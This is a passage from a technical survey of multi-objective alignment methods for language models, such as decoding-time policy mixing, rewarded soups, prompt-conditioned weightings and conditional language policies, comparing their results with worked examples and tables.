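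There are too many possible responses to check them all, so MOD uses beam search. It keeps the K best partial responses, extends each by every possible token, scores the results by their mixed probability, and keeps the best K again. With the usual KL penalty, scoring amounts to taking a weighted average of the specialists' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into token probabilities. The main experiments used K = 1, which makes the search greedy. In the two-word example, greedy search starts with "Definitely" and ends with a reply to which one specialist assigns a very low probability. With K = 2, the search keeps both openings and finds "It depends".

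Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may degrade performance. They also point out that their procedure doesn't produce a policy to sample from, so they can't measure its KL divergence from the reference model. They instead offer example responses as evidence that the text doesn't differ much from the reference model's.

### Two cases where averaging fails

Unlike averaging specialists' parameters, mixing their predictions doesn't depend on how those parameters are arranged. Shi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. With the models as trained, MOD and rewarded soups performed about equally well. The researchers then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one model. An attention layer multiplies queries by keys, so the two sign changes cancel and the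 model's outputs stay the same. MOD's results therefore didn't change, but the soups fell noticeably behind.

The experiment shows that good specialists don't guarantee a good soup. It doesn't show that soups fail in ordinary use, because fine-tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to flip signs like this.

Their second case is a proof that sometimes no soup can produce the best policy. It uses a tiny two-layer network with three possible responses, a uniform reference model and β = 1. Each of three rewards gives 1 to its own response and 0 to the others. For the weighting (0, 1/3, 2/3), the optimal logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, up to a shared constant. Mixing the specialists' logits gives exactly these values. Averaging their parameters with coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ gives logits of λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃², because the network multiplies its two averaged layers together. To match the optimal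 policy, these squares would have to increase in steps of 1/3, which is impossible for non-negative coefficients that add up to 1.

The error in this example is small, though. A soup that uses the weighting as its coefficients gives the most valuable response a probability of 42 per cent instead of the optimal 45 per cent. The proof rules out a general guarantee for soups, but it is weak evidence of how far they fall short of the optimum in a real model.

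### What MOD gained in practice

The main tests started from LLaMA-2-7B. On Reddit summaries, Shi and colleagues trained one PPO specialist for summary quality and one for faithfulness, then tested eleven weightings of the two. MOD generally gave better trade-offs than either soups or training a separate model for each weighting. On assistant conversations, with specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD beat soups on each pair of objectives, but training a model for each weighting did better than MOD for harmlessness and humour.

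They also mixed all three assistant specialists. Their main result is a 12.8 per cent gain over soups at equal weights, from a weighted score of 0.39 to 0.44. The table shows results for this weighting and two others, with the best single specialist for comparison. Weightings are in the order helpfulness, harmlessness, humour.

| Weighting | Method | Weighted score | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
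|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | MOD | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Equal | Rewarded soup | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Equal | Humour specialist alone | 0.66 | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | MOD | 0.65 | −0.19 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | Rewarded soup | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | Humour specialist alone | 0.81 | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | MOD | 0.61 | 0.99 | −0.26 | 0.36 |
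| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Rewarded soup | 0.70 | 1.34 | −0.55 | 0.05 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Helpfulness specialist alone | 0.83 | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |

MOD had the higher weighted score at seven of the ten mixed weightings. The soups scored higher at the other three, where helpfulness had a weight of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. At all ten, the soup was more helpful and MOD was more harmless and funnier, so neither method dominated the other. Some of the gap arises because the two methods trade off the rewards differently at the same weighting.

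The best single specialist had a higher weighted score than both MOD and the soup at all ten weightings. At equal weights, even picking one of the three specialists at random for each prompt would average 0.41, only slightly below MOD. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the exact mixture maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and it may be right to give up some reward to stay closer to the reference model. But we can't check whether this explains the lower scores without a measurement of the KL divergence, which is missing. MOD still offers users something that the specialists don't. At equal weights, for instance, it is more helpful and slightly more harmless than the humour specialist.

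Shi and colleagues also tested specialists trained in other ways. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they trained Alpaca-7B with DPO under four different divergence penalties, and MOD generally outperformed soups under all of them. It was slightly behind MODPO, a variant of DPO that trains a separate model for each weighting. On HelpSteer, they stopped training early to test MOD with imperfect specialists. At equal weights, MOD's average over the five rated qualities beat the soup's under all four penalties (59.5 against 57.8 with the usual KL penalty), but it beat the best single specialist's under only two.

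They also mixed three models that don't share a reference model or a training method, so the derivation doesn't strictly cover this case. One was a seven-billion-parameter coding model, and the other two were 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general response quality. With 75 per cent of the weight on the coding model, the mixture solved 45.1 per cent of coding problems, more than any of the three alone, and scored 44 on mathematics, compared with the coding model's 33. At roughly equal weights, it solved only 22.0 per cent of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three alone.

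The two methods differ most clearly when weights are negative. Shi and colleagues lowered the harmlessness specialist's weight to as little as −4 and raised the helpfulness specialist's weight to keep the total at 1. MOD's responses remained fluent and became steadily more harmful, with the harmlessness score falling from −8.3 to −14.9. The soup still wrote sentences with a helpfulness weight of 2 and a harmlessness weight of −1, but from weights of 3 and −2 on, it repeated a single word. Bone Soups also relies on negative coefficients, although its specialists are trained on similar mixtures and so probably have more similar parameters. MOD's fluency under negative weights is also a safety problem, because anyone who can run a harmlessness specialist and control the decoding can use it to make another model more harmful.

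### Compromises that the specialists rarely produce

The derivation needs specialists that encode how good every response is, including responses they would almost never give. The KL penalty makes this possible. Shi and colleagues illustrate the point with an example that has four responses and no penalty. The first reward gives 1 for A and −1 for B, and the second does the opposite. One of the other two responses, C and D, gets 0.5 from both rewards, and the other gets 0 from both. The first specialist always produces A and the second always produces B, regardless of which of C and D is better. A method that uses only the specialists therefore can't determine whether to choose C or D, whether it relies on averaging or mixing.

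A penalty preserves the information if its slope becomes infinite as a response's probability approaches zero, because an optimal specialist then never assigns zero probability to a response that the reference model could give. The KL penalty has this property. However, the specialists' small probabilities also have to be accurate, and training does little to make them so.

Take three responses. The first reward pays 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.75 for C. The second pays 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.75 for C. For a user who weights the two equally, C is the best response, with a scalarised reward of 0.75 against 0.5 for the others. With no penalty, the specialists never produce C, and the product of their probabilities is zero for every response, so the mixing rule gives no answer at all. Now add a uniform reference model and set β = 0.1:

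| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact first specialist | 92.4% | 0.004% | 7.6% |
| Exact second specialist | 0.004% | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| Equal mixture of the two | 7.1% | 7.1% | 85.9% |
| First specialist with C too low | 99.9% | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| Second specialist with C too low | 0.004% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Equal mixture of these two | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.2% |

The exact specialists each produce C less than 8 per cent of the time, yet their mixture produces it about 86 per cent of the time, which is exactly the optimal rate. In the lower half of the table, each specialist's probability for C drops to 0.1 per cent, and the difference goes to its most likely response. The mixture then produces C about 7 per cent of the time, and a greedy search would never choose it.

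Each specialist's own objective falls by only about 0.007, from 0.898 to 0.891, while the mixture's objective falls by about 0.157, more than twenty times as much. Watching the reward during training wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each specialist's average reward rises from 0.98 to almost 1. The loss comes entirely from the KL penalty. A developer could easily conclude that the second pair of specialists was better than the first.

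Shi and colleagues prove that a mixture of imperfect specialists has a loss, measured in units of β, of at most 2e^C · L. Here L is the largest error in any response's log-probability, and C is a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model to each specialist, exact or imperfect. If every specialist is nearly exact for every response, the mixture is nearly optimal. But the bound is loose when a specialist gets a rare response badly wrong. In the example, the bound is about 83, though no reward exceeds 1. Near-exactness is harder to achieve for real responses, because errors in the log-probabilities of individual tokens can add up over hundreds of tokens.

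Wang and colleagues study the same weakness in their work on conditional language policies, which include logit mixing as a special case. They prove that mixing is near-optimal under a coverage condition, namely that the specialists' policies overlap sufficiently. They also show that combining separately trained specialists can fail when the optimal policies for the separate rewards are too far apart, and give an example where it fails but joint training succeeds.

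The three responses show why joint training can help. Suppose a model's only parameters are one logit for each response. Averaging two such models is the same as mixing their logits, so a soup of the imperfect specialists misses C just as the mixture does. In joint training, the developer picks a weighting, generates a response with the combined model and uses the response's scalarised reward to update all the parts. At equal weights, C earns 0.75 while A and B earn 0.5, so training raises C's logit in both parts. Training a specialist alone makes C less likely, because the specialist's best response earns 1 and C earns less.

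### Training the mixed parts together

PRISM keeps the mixing rule but trains the parts on responses from the mixture. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, give it one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy for all of them. The negative policy learns to produce responses that fail on at least one reward, and the decoder subtracts its logits:

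z = α₁z₁ + … + αₙzₙ − γz₋

The coefficients α set the trade-off, and γ sets how strongly the decoder avoids failures. They must satisfy α₁ + … + αₙ − γ = 1 so that the reference model cancels, which is also why MOD's weights add up to 1. For example, two rewards could each have a coefficient of 0.75, with γ at 0.5.

All the policies share one network. A short prefix, made of trainable vectors instead of words, selects which policy the network acts as. In each round of training, the current mixture generates a group of responses, and GRPO trains each positive policy on its own reward by comparing responses within the group. These updates change both the shared network and the policy's prefix. Updates for the negative policy change only its prefix, so that the network doesn't learn the bad behaviour.

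Because the responses come from the mixture, PRISM should be less likely to lose a compromise such as C. If the mixture mostly produces A and B in equal numbers, the average reward in a group is about 0.5 on either objective. C earns 0.75, which is above average for both positive policies, so both learn to produce it more often. This is an inference from the training procedure that Liang and colleagues don't test directly.

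The science experiments reward correct answers and adherence to a required format. Each baseline trains a single policy on a combined reward. The GRPO baselines add or multiply the rewards, while GDPO standardises each reward before adding them. The overall score averages results on two question sets, ScienceQA and GPQA.

| Starting model | Best baseline | PRISM | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
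| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 44.96 | 62.73 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.30 | 71.34 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.71 | 69.31 | 0.6 |

The middle gain appears to result from a calculation error. For every other entry, the score on each question set is the mean of three percentages: correct format, correct answer, and both. PRISM's percentages on GPQA for that model are 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67, which average 47.6, but the paper reports 58.45. With the correct average, PRISM's overall score is about 65.9 and its gain is 2.6 points.

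Most of the large gain on the DeepSeek model comes from formatting. On GPQA, PRISM followed the format 81 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the best baseline, while its accuracy was only about two points higher. Liang and colleagues also report that PRISM ranked first among the reinforcement learning methods on tool use and on helpfulness and safety. The science results support training separate policies rather than adding up rewards, but they include no comparison with MOD or soups. Correctness and formatting also conflict much less than helpfulness and harmlessness, so these tests provide little evidence about coverage of a Pareto front.

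### One guiding model for a frozen base

Shi and colleagues show how small specialists can steer a larger model that has not been trained on the objectives. The decoder multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the small specialists' mixed probability, then divides by the probability from the small model before it was specialised. The ratio of the two small-model probabilities measures how much the training favoured that token.

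GenARM, a later method, trains small language models as guides for this purpose. Each guide learns from pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher probability, and its log-probabilities serve as rewards for individual tokens. With several objectives, GenARM trains one guide for each, then weights their log-probabilities by the reward weighting and adds them. The guides learn separately, so this approach has the same potential weakness as mixing specialists.

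Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace the separate guides with a single one that takes the weighting as an input. The name stands for preference-aware autoregressive reward model. For a weighting w, the decoder chooses each token from

π_base(s | x, y_<t) · π_guide(s | x, y_<t; w)^(1/β)

after rescaling. The base model stays frozen. PARM is therefore a hybrid of the two approaches, since it conditions a model on the weighting and also mixes predictions during decoding.

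The guide receives the weighting through an adapter, which adds BWA to each frozen matrix where LoRA would add BA. W is a small square matrix. Part of it is the same for all weightings, so that the guide can learn what the objectives have in common, and a linear layer computes the rest from the weighting. At each training step, Lin and colleagues draw a random weighting, build the corresponding guide, and compute its loss on preference pairs for each objective. They then sum the losses in proportion to the weighting and update the adapter. This trains the guide on compromises between objectives, but it uses existing pairs of responses rather than text generated by the combined system.

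They tested the methods on helpfulness and harmlessness at eleven weightings, with Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-65B as base models. A seven-billion-parameter guide steered each model. For Alpaca-65B, they used MOD's small-specialist version and left out soups and ordinary MOD, which would have required training two 65-billion-parameter specialists. In a third test, a 1.1-billion-parameter guide steered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at 36 weightings.

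| Test | Method | Hypervolume | Average scalarised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, two objectives | Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| | MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| | GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| | PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |
| Alpaca-65B, two objectives | MOD, small specialists | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| | GenARM | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| | PARM | 121.73 | 3.46 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, three objectives | MOD, small specialists | 42.92 | 0.92 |
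| | GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 |
| | PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 |

PARM came first on both measures in every test. In the first two, GenARM beat MOD on hypervolume but had a much lower average return, and Lin and colleagues observed that GenARM's results clustered and left gaps along the front. Its guides could reach good trade-offs, but often not the ones the weighting specified. MOD clearly beat soups on Alpaca-7B, which agrees with the results of Shi and colleagues for the same model family and similar data.

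PARM differs from GenARM in its joint training and its new adapter. In an ablation on Alpaca-7B that helps separate their effects, Lin and colleagues kept the joint training but gave the guide the simpler adapter from *Panacea*, which uses the weighting only to scale a few of the adapter's components. Hypervolume was 101.81, barely above GenARM's 99.34, but the average return doubled from 0.80 to 1.62. The new adapter raised the two measures to 113.38 and 2.59. Joint training thus seems to have mainly improved how well the guide followed the weighting, while most of the gain in hypervolume came from the adapter. This split is approximate because PARM's one guide was trained for two epochs and each of GenARM's two guides for one.

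## Stating the weighting in the prompt

PARM passes the weighting to its guide through a special adapter. A simpler way to condition a policy is to write the weighting into the prompt as text. The developer puts a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the user's question and trains one model to respond accordingly. The network needs no new parts, and a user changes the balance by changing the numbers. Jang and colleagues' prompted policy was similar, but the sentences in its prompt could only turn each preference on or off.

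A language model processes the line stating the weighting as ordinary tokens. Pre-training may have taught it that 0.8 is more than 0.2, but not how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in harmlessness. Later training has to teach this by favouring different responses for different weightings.

### Why training can leave the numbers unused

This approach mainly fails when the model responds in much the same way whatever weighting the prompt states. Its results for all the weightings then cluster around one point, which researchers call a collapsed front.

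Collapse is a risk because ignoring the numbers may cost little. Suppose a policy's average rewards R₁ and R₂ don't depend on the weighting. Its scalarised reward, averaged over the weightings used in training, is then

E[ w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ ] = E[w₁]·R₁ + E[w₂]·R₂

Lee and colleagues point out that a model which ignores the weighting is in effect trained for the average weighting. For example, suppose a model could reach average scores of (1, 5), (4, 4) or (5, 1) on two rewards, and training uses the weightings (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) equally often. A model that follows the weighting gets an average weighted reward of (5 + 4 + 5)/3, or about 4.67, while one that always delivers (4, 4) gets 4. If the model starts at (2, 2), improving to (4, 4) for every weighting adds 2 points, and learning to follow the weighting adds only another 0.67. The average weighted reward can therefore rise substantially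 during training while the model still ignores the weighting.

### Directional preference alignment

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, introduced directional preference alignment (DPA). (The first author, Haoxiang Wang, is not the Kaiwen Wang who led the work on conditional language policies.) DPA starts with a reward model that gives each response several scores, one per quality. The user's preference is a direction in the space of these scores, written as a unit vector v, so that v₁² + … + vₖ² = 1. A response's overall score is

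R = v₁r₁ + … + vₖrₖ

Only the direction of v affects which response scores highest, because doubling v doubles every score. Unlike a weighting, v can have negative entries, so a user can ask for less of something.

With v = (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity, a long response that scores (4, 3) gets 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4. A shorter one that scores (3.5, 1) gets 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, so DPA keeps the shorter one. With v = (1, 0), the longer response would score higher, 4 to 3.5. The choice switches when the penalty on verbosity is a quarter as large as the coefficient on helpfulness, because the longer response gains half a point of helpfulness but adds two points of verbosity.

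A penalty on verbosity is the same as a positive weight on brevity, if brevity is defined as minus the verbosity score. The direction (0.8, −0.6) on helpfulness and verbosity then corresponds to a weighting of about (0.57, 0.43) on helpfulness and brevity, after scaling the weights to sum to 1.

DPA trains the policy in rounds, each with three steps:

1. Draw prompts and directions at random, and have the current model generate several responses to each prompt with the direction written in its system prompt.
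2. Score the responses along that direction and keep the best one.
3. Fine-tune a model to reproduce the kept responses, given the prompt and the direction.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the text in the training examples. It teaches the model to use the direction when different directions lead to different winners. Suppose the long response wins for half of the directions and the short one for the other half. A model that ignores the direction can do no better than give each response a probability of 50 per cent, while a model that uses it can give the winner a probability close to 100 per cent. If the same response wins for every direction, the example teaches the model nothing about the direction.

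This creates a problem in the first round, because an ordinary chat model hasn't learned to vary its responses with the direction. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model to produce responses with requested scores, and used it to generate the first candidates, 80 per prompt across a range of scores. In later rounds, they drew five directions for each prompt, had the latest DPA model generate 16 responses per direction, and kept one of the 16.

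They restarted fine-tuning from the same initial model in every round. They also alternated between two halves of the prompts, so that the model never generated candidates for prompts it had already trained on. They included the dataset's original responses as about 15 per cent of each round's data to limit how much the model forgot.

The experiment used Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, for both the policy and the reward model. The reward model was trained on HelpSteer, whose responses were rated by people, and UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated by GPT-4. The directions, which give the weights on helpfulness and verbosity, ranged from (1, 0) to about (0.71, −0.71) and were evenly spaced by angle. Wang and colleagues saw no need to reward verbosity, because training for helpfulness already makes responses longer. Expressed as weights on helpfulness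 and brevity that sum to 1, the range is (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so the experiment did not test preferences that put brevity above helpfulness.

The main comparison was with Zephyr-β, which was trained with DPO from the same starting point on the same dataset. On 2,000 validation prompts, DPA's front dominated Zephyr-β from the first round on, and each of the four rounds improved on the one before. However, the scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares responses to 805 prompts with reference answers, DPA was only competitive with Zephyr-β. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo's preferences differ from their reward model's, so some of the gain on the validation prompts may come from fitting the reward model's preferences.

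### Requesting scores instead of a weighting

The model that supplied DPA's first candidates was trained with SteerLM, a 2023 method that writes target scores into the prompt. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds on the same idea. The developer scores existing responses on every objective, writes each response's scores into its prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. For example, if a response scores 3.1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, its training prompt lists those numbers as the target scores.

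This gives some protection against collapse. If two responses to the same prompt have different scores, they come with different numbers, so the numbers carry information about the response even when one response is better on every objective. In DPA, by contrast, the model learns nothing about the numbers from a response that wins in every direction.

After this offline stage, RiC adds online rounds. The model generates new responses, the developer keeps those that score well enough, and the model trains on them. When Lee and colleagues ran RiC, they generated 20,000 responses per round and set the threshold for each reward at its 70th percentile.

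Users have a weighting in mind, not a list of scores, so RiC needs a rule that maps each weighting to target scores. Writing this rule requires knowing the range of each reward. Suppose two rewards each run from 0 to 5, and the front passes through (1, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 1). A rule that sets each target in proportion to its weight turns (0.5, 0.5) into targets of (2.5, 2.5), although the model could achieve (4, 4). Setting both targets to the maximum gives (5, 5), which the model cannot achieve. A good rule would set targets of about (4, 4), but this requires knowing the shape of the front in advance.

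Haoxiang Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested SteerLM. They chose five levels of verbosity and looked up the highest helpfulness score in UltraFeedback for each one. Some response has reached each of these targets, but it may have answered a different prompt. Their example is a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A very short summary of the play can hardly be that helpful, so the training data contains no such combination and the model's response may be unpredictable. A weighting or a direction avoids this problem because, for every prompt, some response scores highest under it.

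RiC may also stop improving early. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, found that on Reddit summaries RiC's front was well spread early in training but barely advanced after that. They suspect that supervised fine-tuning is the cause. DPA also uses supervised fine-tuning, but its front was still advancing in the fourth round, so the choice of training responses probably matters as well.

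### Labelling pairs by the weighting

Gupta and colleagues' own method is multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO). It learns from comparisons between the model's own responses, and the weighting decides which response in a pair counts as better. For each prompt, the developer draws a weighting and writes it into the prompt, and the model generates two responses. The reward models score both without seeing the weighting. The response with the higher scalarised reward becomes y₊ and the other becomes y₋. The model then minimises the usual DPO loss:

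L = −log σ( β log[ π(y₊ | x′) / π_ref(y₊ | x′) ] − β log[ π(y₋ | x′) / π_ref(y₋ | x′) ] )

Here x′ is the prompt with the weighting included, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss raises the probability of y₊ relative to y₋ when the prompt contains this weighting.

Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.8.

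| Weighting (helpfulness, harmlessness) | First response | Second response | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.78 | 0.56 | First |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.74 | Second |

Training on these two responses therefore pushes the model in opposite directions under the two weightings, and the model can fit both preferences only by using the weights in the prompt. If the second response scored 0.5 and 0.2 instead, the first would score higher under every weighting. Training on the pair would still improve the model's responses, but it would not teach the model to follow the weighting.

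Gupta and colleagues trained two small sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on assistant conversations, scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on Reddit summaries, scored for quality and faithfulness. They rescaled every reward to run roughly from 0 to 1 and tested eleven weightings. For both tasks and both sizes, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of RiC, rewarded soups, and a prompted policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

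MO-ODPO didn't dominate soups of specialists trained with the same online DPO algorithm. The soups had a very wide front and scored highest on each single objective, but MO-ODPO gave better compromises in between because each specialist did poorly on the other's objective. This is the paper's most informative comparison for choosing between conditioning and combining, because it holds the training algorithm fixed. Total training was also equal, at two epochs for the conditioned model and one for each specialist.

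Since a model can learn to exploit its reward models, Gupta and colleagues also used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge 1,000 responses from each method. They requested weightings of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. In each comparison, MO-ODPO's win rate was between 3 and 15 per cent higher than the other method's. The gap was smallest against the prompted policy trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that prompt conditioning accounts for part of the advantage over soups.

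An example from Gupta and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge responsiveness from a single response. A user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With 80 per cent of the weight on helpfulness, MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks. With 80 per cent on harmlessness, it refused and mentioned fines and prison. Gupta and colleagues regard the first response as both helpful and harmless, but neither response gave the user what they asked for. The prompted reinforcement learning policy followed the weights more closely in this example, but with worse consequences, because it suggested a fake CV when most of the weight was on helpfulness and flatly refused when most of it was on harmlessness.

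The order in which MO-ODPO learned also fits the earlier arithmetic about collapse. On Reddit summaries, its rewards were already above RiC's after one epoch, but its results were bunched together and spread out considerably with further training. Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO could still collapse if they sampled the training weightings badly, and they acknowledge that the numbers in the prompt guide the response but don't guarantee it.

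### A reproduction that stayed collapsed

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that they couldn't get MO-ODPO to produce a spread-out front. They trained low-rank adapters on LLaMA-2-7B with BeaverTails prompts, first for harmlessness and helpfulness and then for humour and helpfulness. They had no code that would run in their setting, so they wrote their own version with the original loss, prompt format and way of building pairs, and rescaled the rewards as Gupta and colleagues had done. They also tried several learning rates, values of β and ways of sampling the weightings. The scores stayed close together through four epochs, though the extra training raised them slightly.

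Lee and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss, which depends only on which of two responses has the higher scalarised reward. A weighting therefore has an effect only if it changes which response wins. A starting model whose responses hardly vary on both objectives will produce few pairs where this happens. Suppose it refuses a harmful request 90 per cent of the time and answers it 10 per cent of the time, whatever weighting the prompt states. Only 18 per cent of pairs will contain one refusal and one answer, while a set of 16 responses, as in DPA, will contain both kinds about 81 per cent of the time.

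The scale of the rewards also matters, as in any weighted sum. Rescaling should prevent one reward from deciding nearly every label, but even when two rewards have the same range, one can vary much more than the other within a typical pair.

Lee and colleagues also note that Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model for longer, and updated all its parameters instead of an adapter. Counted in prompts, four epochs on BeaverTails come to about 120,000, while two epochs on the full set of assistant conversations would come to about 320,000. Lee and colleagues conclude that the spread of the front depends mainly on how steerable the starting model is, and they attribute the collapse to their setting rather than to MO-ODPO.

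Lee and colleagues' other results complicate this explanation. The harmlessness and helpfulness reward models disagreed on about three quarters of BeaverTails pairs. If the pairs in training were similar, the same share of labels would flip between the weightings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which would give the model plenty of information about what the numbers mean. Their own method, MAESTRO, also states the weighting in the prompt, and it produced a wide front with the same base model and the same kind of adapter. So LLaMA-2-7B can learn to use the numbers under some form of training.

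MAESTRO differs from MO-ODPO in using PPO, which takes the size of the reward into account. If two responses score (0.60, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.61), their scalarised rewards at equal weights are 0.550 and 0.555. DPO pushes the model towards the second as strongly as if it were far better, so near-ties add noise to training. MAESTRO's prompt also describes each objective in words, while MO-ODPO's gives only a name and a number. When Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO without these descriptions, its front lost coverage at the extremes, so the lack of descriptions may explain part of MO-ODPO's collapse.

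The failed reproduction shows that a developer can follow the published method on a common open model and end up with a policy that doesn't respond to the weighting. It doesn't refute the original results, because the model, the data and the amount of training all differed, and Lee and colleagues were testing MO-ODPO against their own method.

### Tying the weighting to the rewards obtained

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, address the problem in the training objective itself. Their method, multi-objective control (MOC), puts each objective's weight in the prompt after a marker for that objective, and trains the model with PPO. It adds a penalty when the rewards obtained don't match the weighting requested. For a weighting w, it maximises

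c₁ · (w₁J₁ + … + wₘJₘ) − c₂ · max( 0, D(R, w) − φ )

Each Jᵢ is the usual training objective for one reward. D(R, w) is the mean squared difference between the average rewards R and the weighting w, and φ is a tolerance, set to 0.1. This comparison only makes sense if the rewards are on a similar scale to the weights, so MOC subtracts each reward's running average, divides by twice its standard deviation and adds 1.

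While the penalty is active, the net push on objective i (with two objectives) is proportional to

c₁wᵢ − c₂(Rᵢ − wᵢ)

Suppose the user requests (0.8, 0.2) and the model's responses are average on both objectives, so R = (1, 1). Then D = (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, which is over the tolerance. With c₁ and c₂ both at 0.5, the push is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 on the first objective and 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 on the second. A plain weighted sum would push both rewards up, in the ratio 4 to 1. Adding the penalty pushes the first reward up and the second down, which makes it much harder for one response style to satisfy every weighting.

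MOC sets c₁ and c₂ afresh for each response during training. Ideally, they would make the combined gradient as short as possible. A known result in multi-objective optimisation guarantees that this shortest gradient either improves both terms or is zero, in which case no small step can improve both. Finding it exactly would require a separate gradient for every objective over all the trained parameters, so MOC instead minimises an upper bound that uses only PPO's estimates of how much better each response was than expected. PPO already computes these estimates, and minimising the bound has a simple exact solution.

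A toy task shows how the penalty can help. A simulated fisherman spends 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time. Every way of dividing the time yields about 100 items, so the front is a straight line from all fish to all wood. A weighted sum gives no reason to mix the two. With more than half of the weight on wood, for instance, the best policy is to gather only wood. Separate models trained on weighted sums didn't follow the weightings consistently, and one objective often dominated. A single MOC model reached the front, with fish and wood close to the requested proportions.

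The drawback is that the penalty can count against a model for scoring too high. After rescaling, an average response scores 1 on each objective, and no weight exceeds 1. A weight of 0.2 therefore sets a target 1.6 standard deviations below the average. A user who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.2 is willing to trade some of it for helpfulness, but probably doesn't want the model to be more harmful for no benefit. He et al. acknowledge that higher rewards aren't always better for their purpose, which is to match what the user requested. MOC's weights are therefore partly target scores, as in RiC, although MOC also rewards higher scores and needs no separate rule to turn weights into targets.

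In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with adapters on assistant conversations, using eleven weightings. They measured responsiveness with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when every pair of weightings gives results in the right order. Tau does not measure how far apart the results are, so they also report the average distance between them. Higher is better for every measure in the table.

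| Objectives and measure | MOC | RiC | Per-weighting training | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness: hypervolume | 14.176 | 6.692 | 6.769 | 6.100 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average distance | 1.439 | 1.260 | 1.057 | 1.005 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness: hypervolume | 10.220 | 9.257 | 9.047 | 8.905 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
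| Average distance | 1.600 | 1.363 | 1.110 | 1.015 |

MOC clearly didn't collapse, and its results were the most spread out for both pairs. He and colleagues write that it significantly outperforms all the baselines on tau, but per-weighting training also scored 1.00 on both pairs.

The hypervolume for humour and helpfulness needs more caution. MOC's figure is more than twice that of per-weighting training. That baseline should be hard to beat at the ends of the front, where it optimises a single reward. It covers only five weightings, which lowers its hypervolume somewhat but probably not by half. The baseline runs may have performed well below what the model could achieve, in which case part of MOC's lead comes from weak baselines.

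MOC also ordered the results correctly for four random sets of weightings it had not seen in training, for both pairs of objectives, while RiC's tau ranged from 0.6 to 1. MOC had the higher hypervolume each time. These weightings all lay between ones used in training, which were only 0.1 apart, so the test shows smooth interpolation over short gaps. With a model from the Qwen2.5 family, tau was 0.964, which means one pair out of 55 was in the wrong order.

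## Building the weighting into the model's parameters

A model that reads the weighting in its prompt may fail to learn how the numbers should affect its responses. The developer can instead compute some of the model's parameters from the weighting, so that a different weighting gives a different network. Rewarded soups do this only after the specialists have finished training. Conditional language policies, Panacea and LambdaMix do it at every training step. They build the network for some weighting, generate responses with it, and use the responses' reward scores to update the parameters it was built from.

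### Conditional language policies

Kaiwen Wang and colleagues, at Google, designed conditional language policies (CLP) so that a user can set both the weighting of the rewards and the strength of the KL penalty. The developer first chooses which of the network's parameters will depend on these settings. CLP keeps one copy of the chosen parameters for each objective, θ₁, …, θₘ, and a single copy of all the others. Every copy starts from the reference model. A training step then has five parts:

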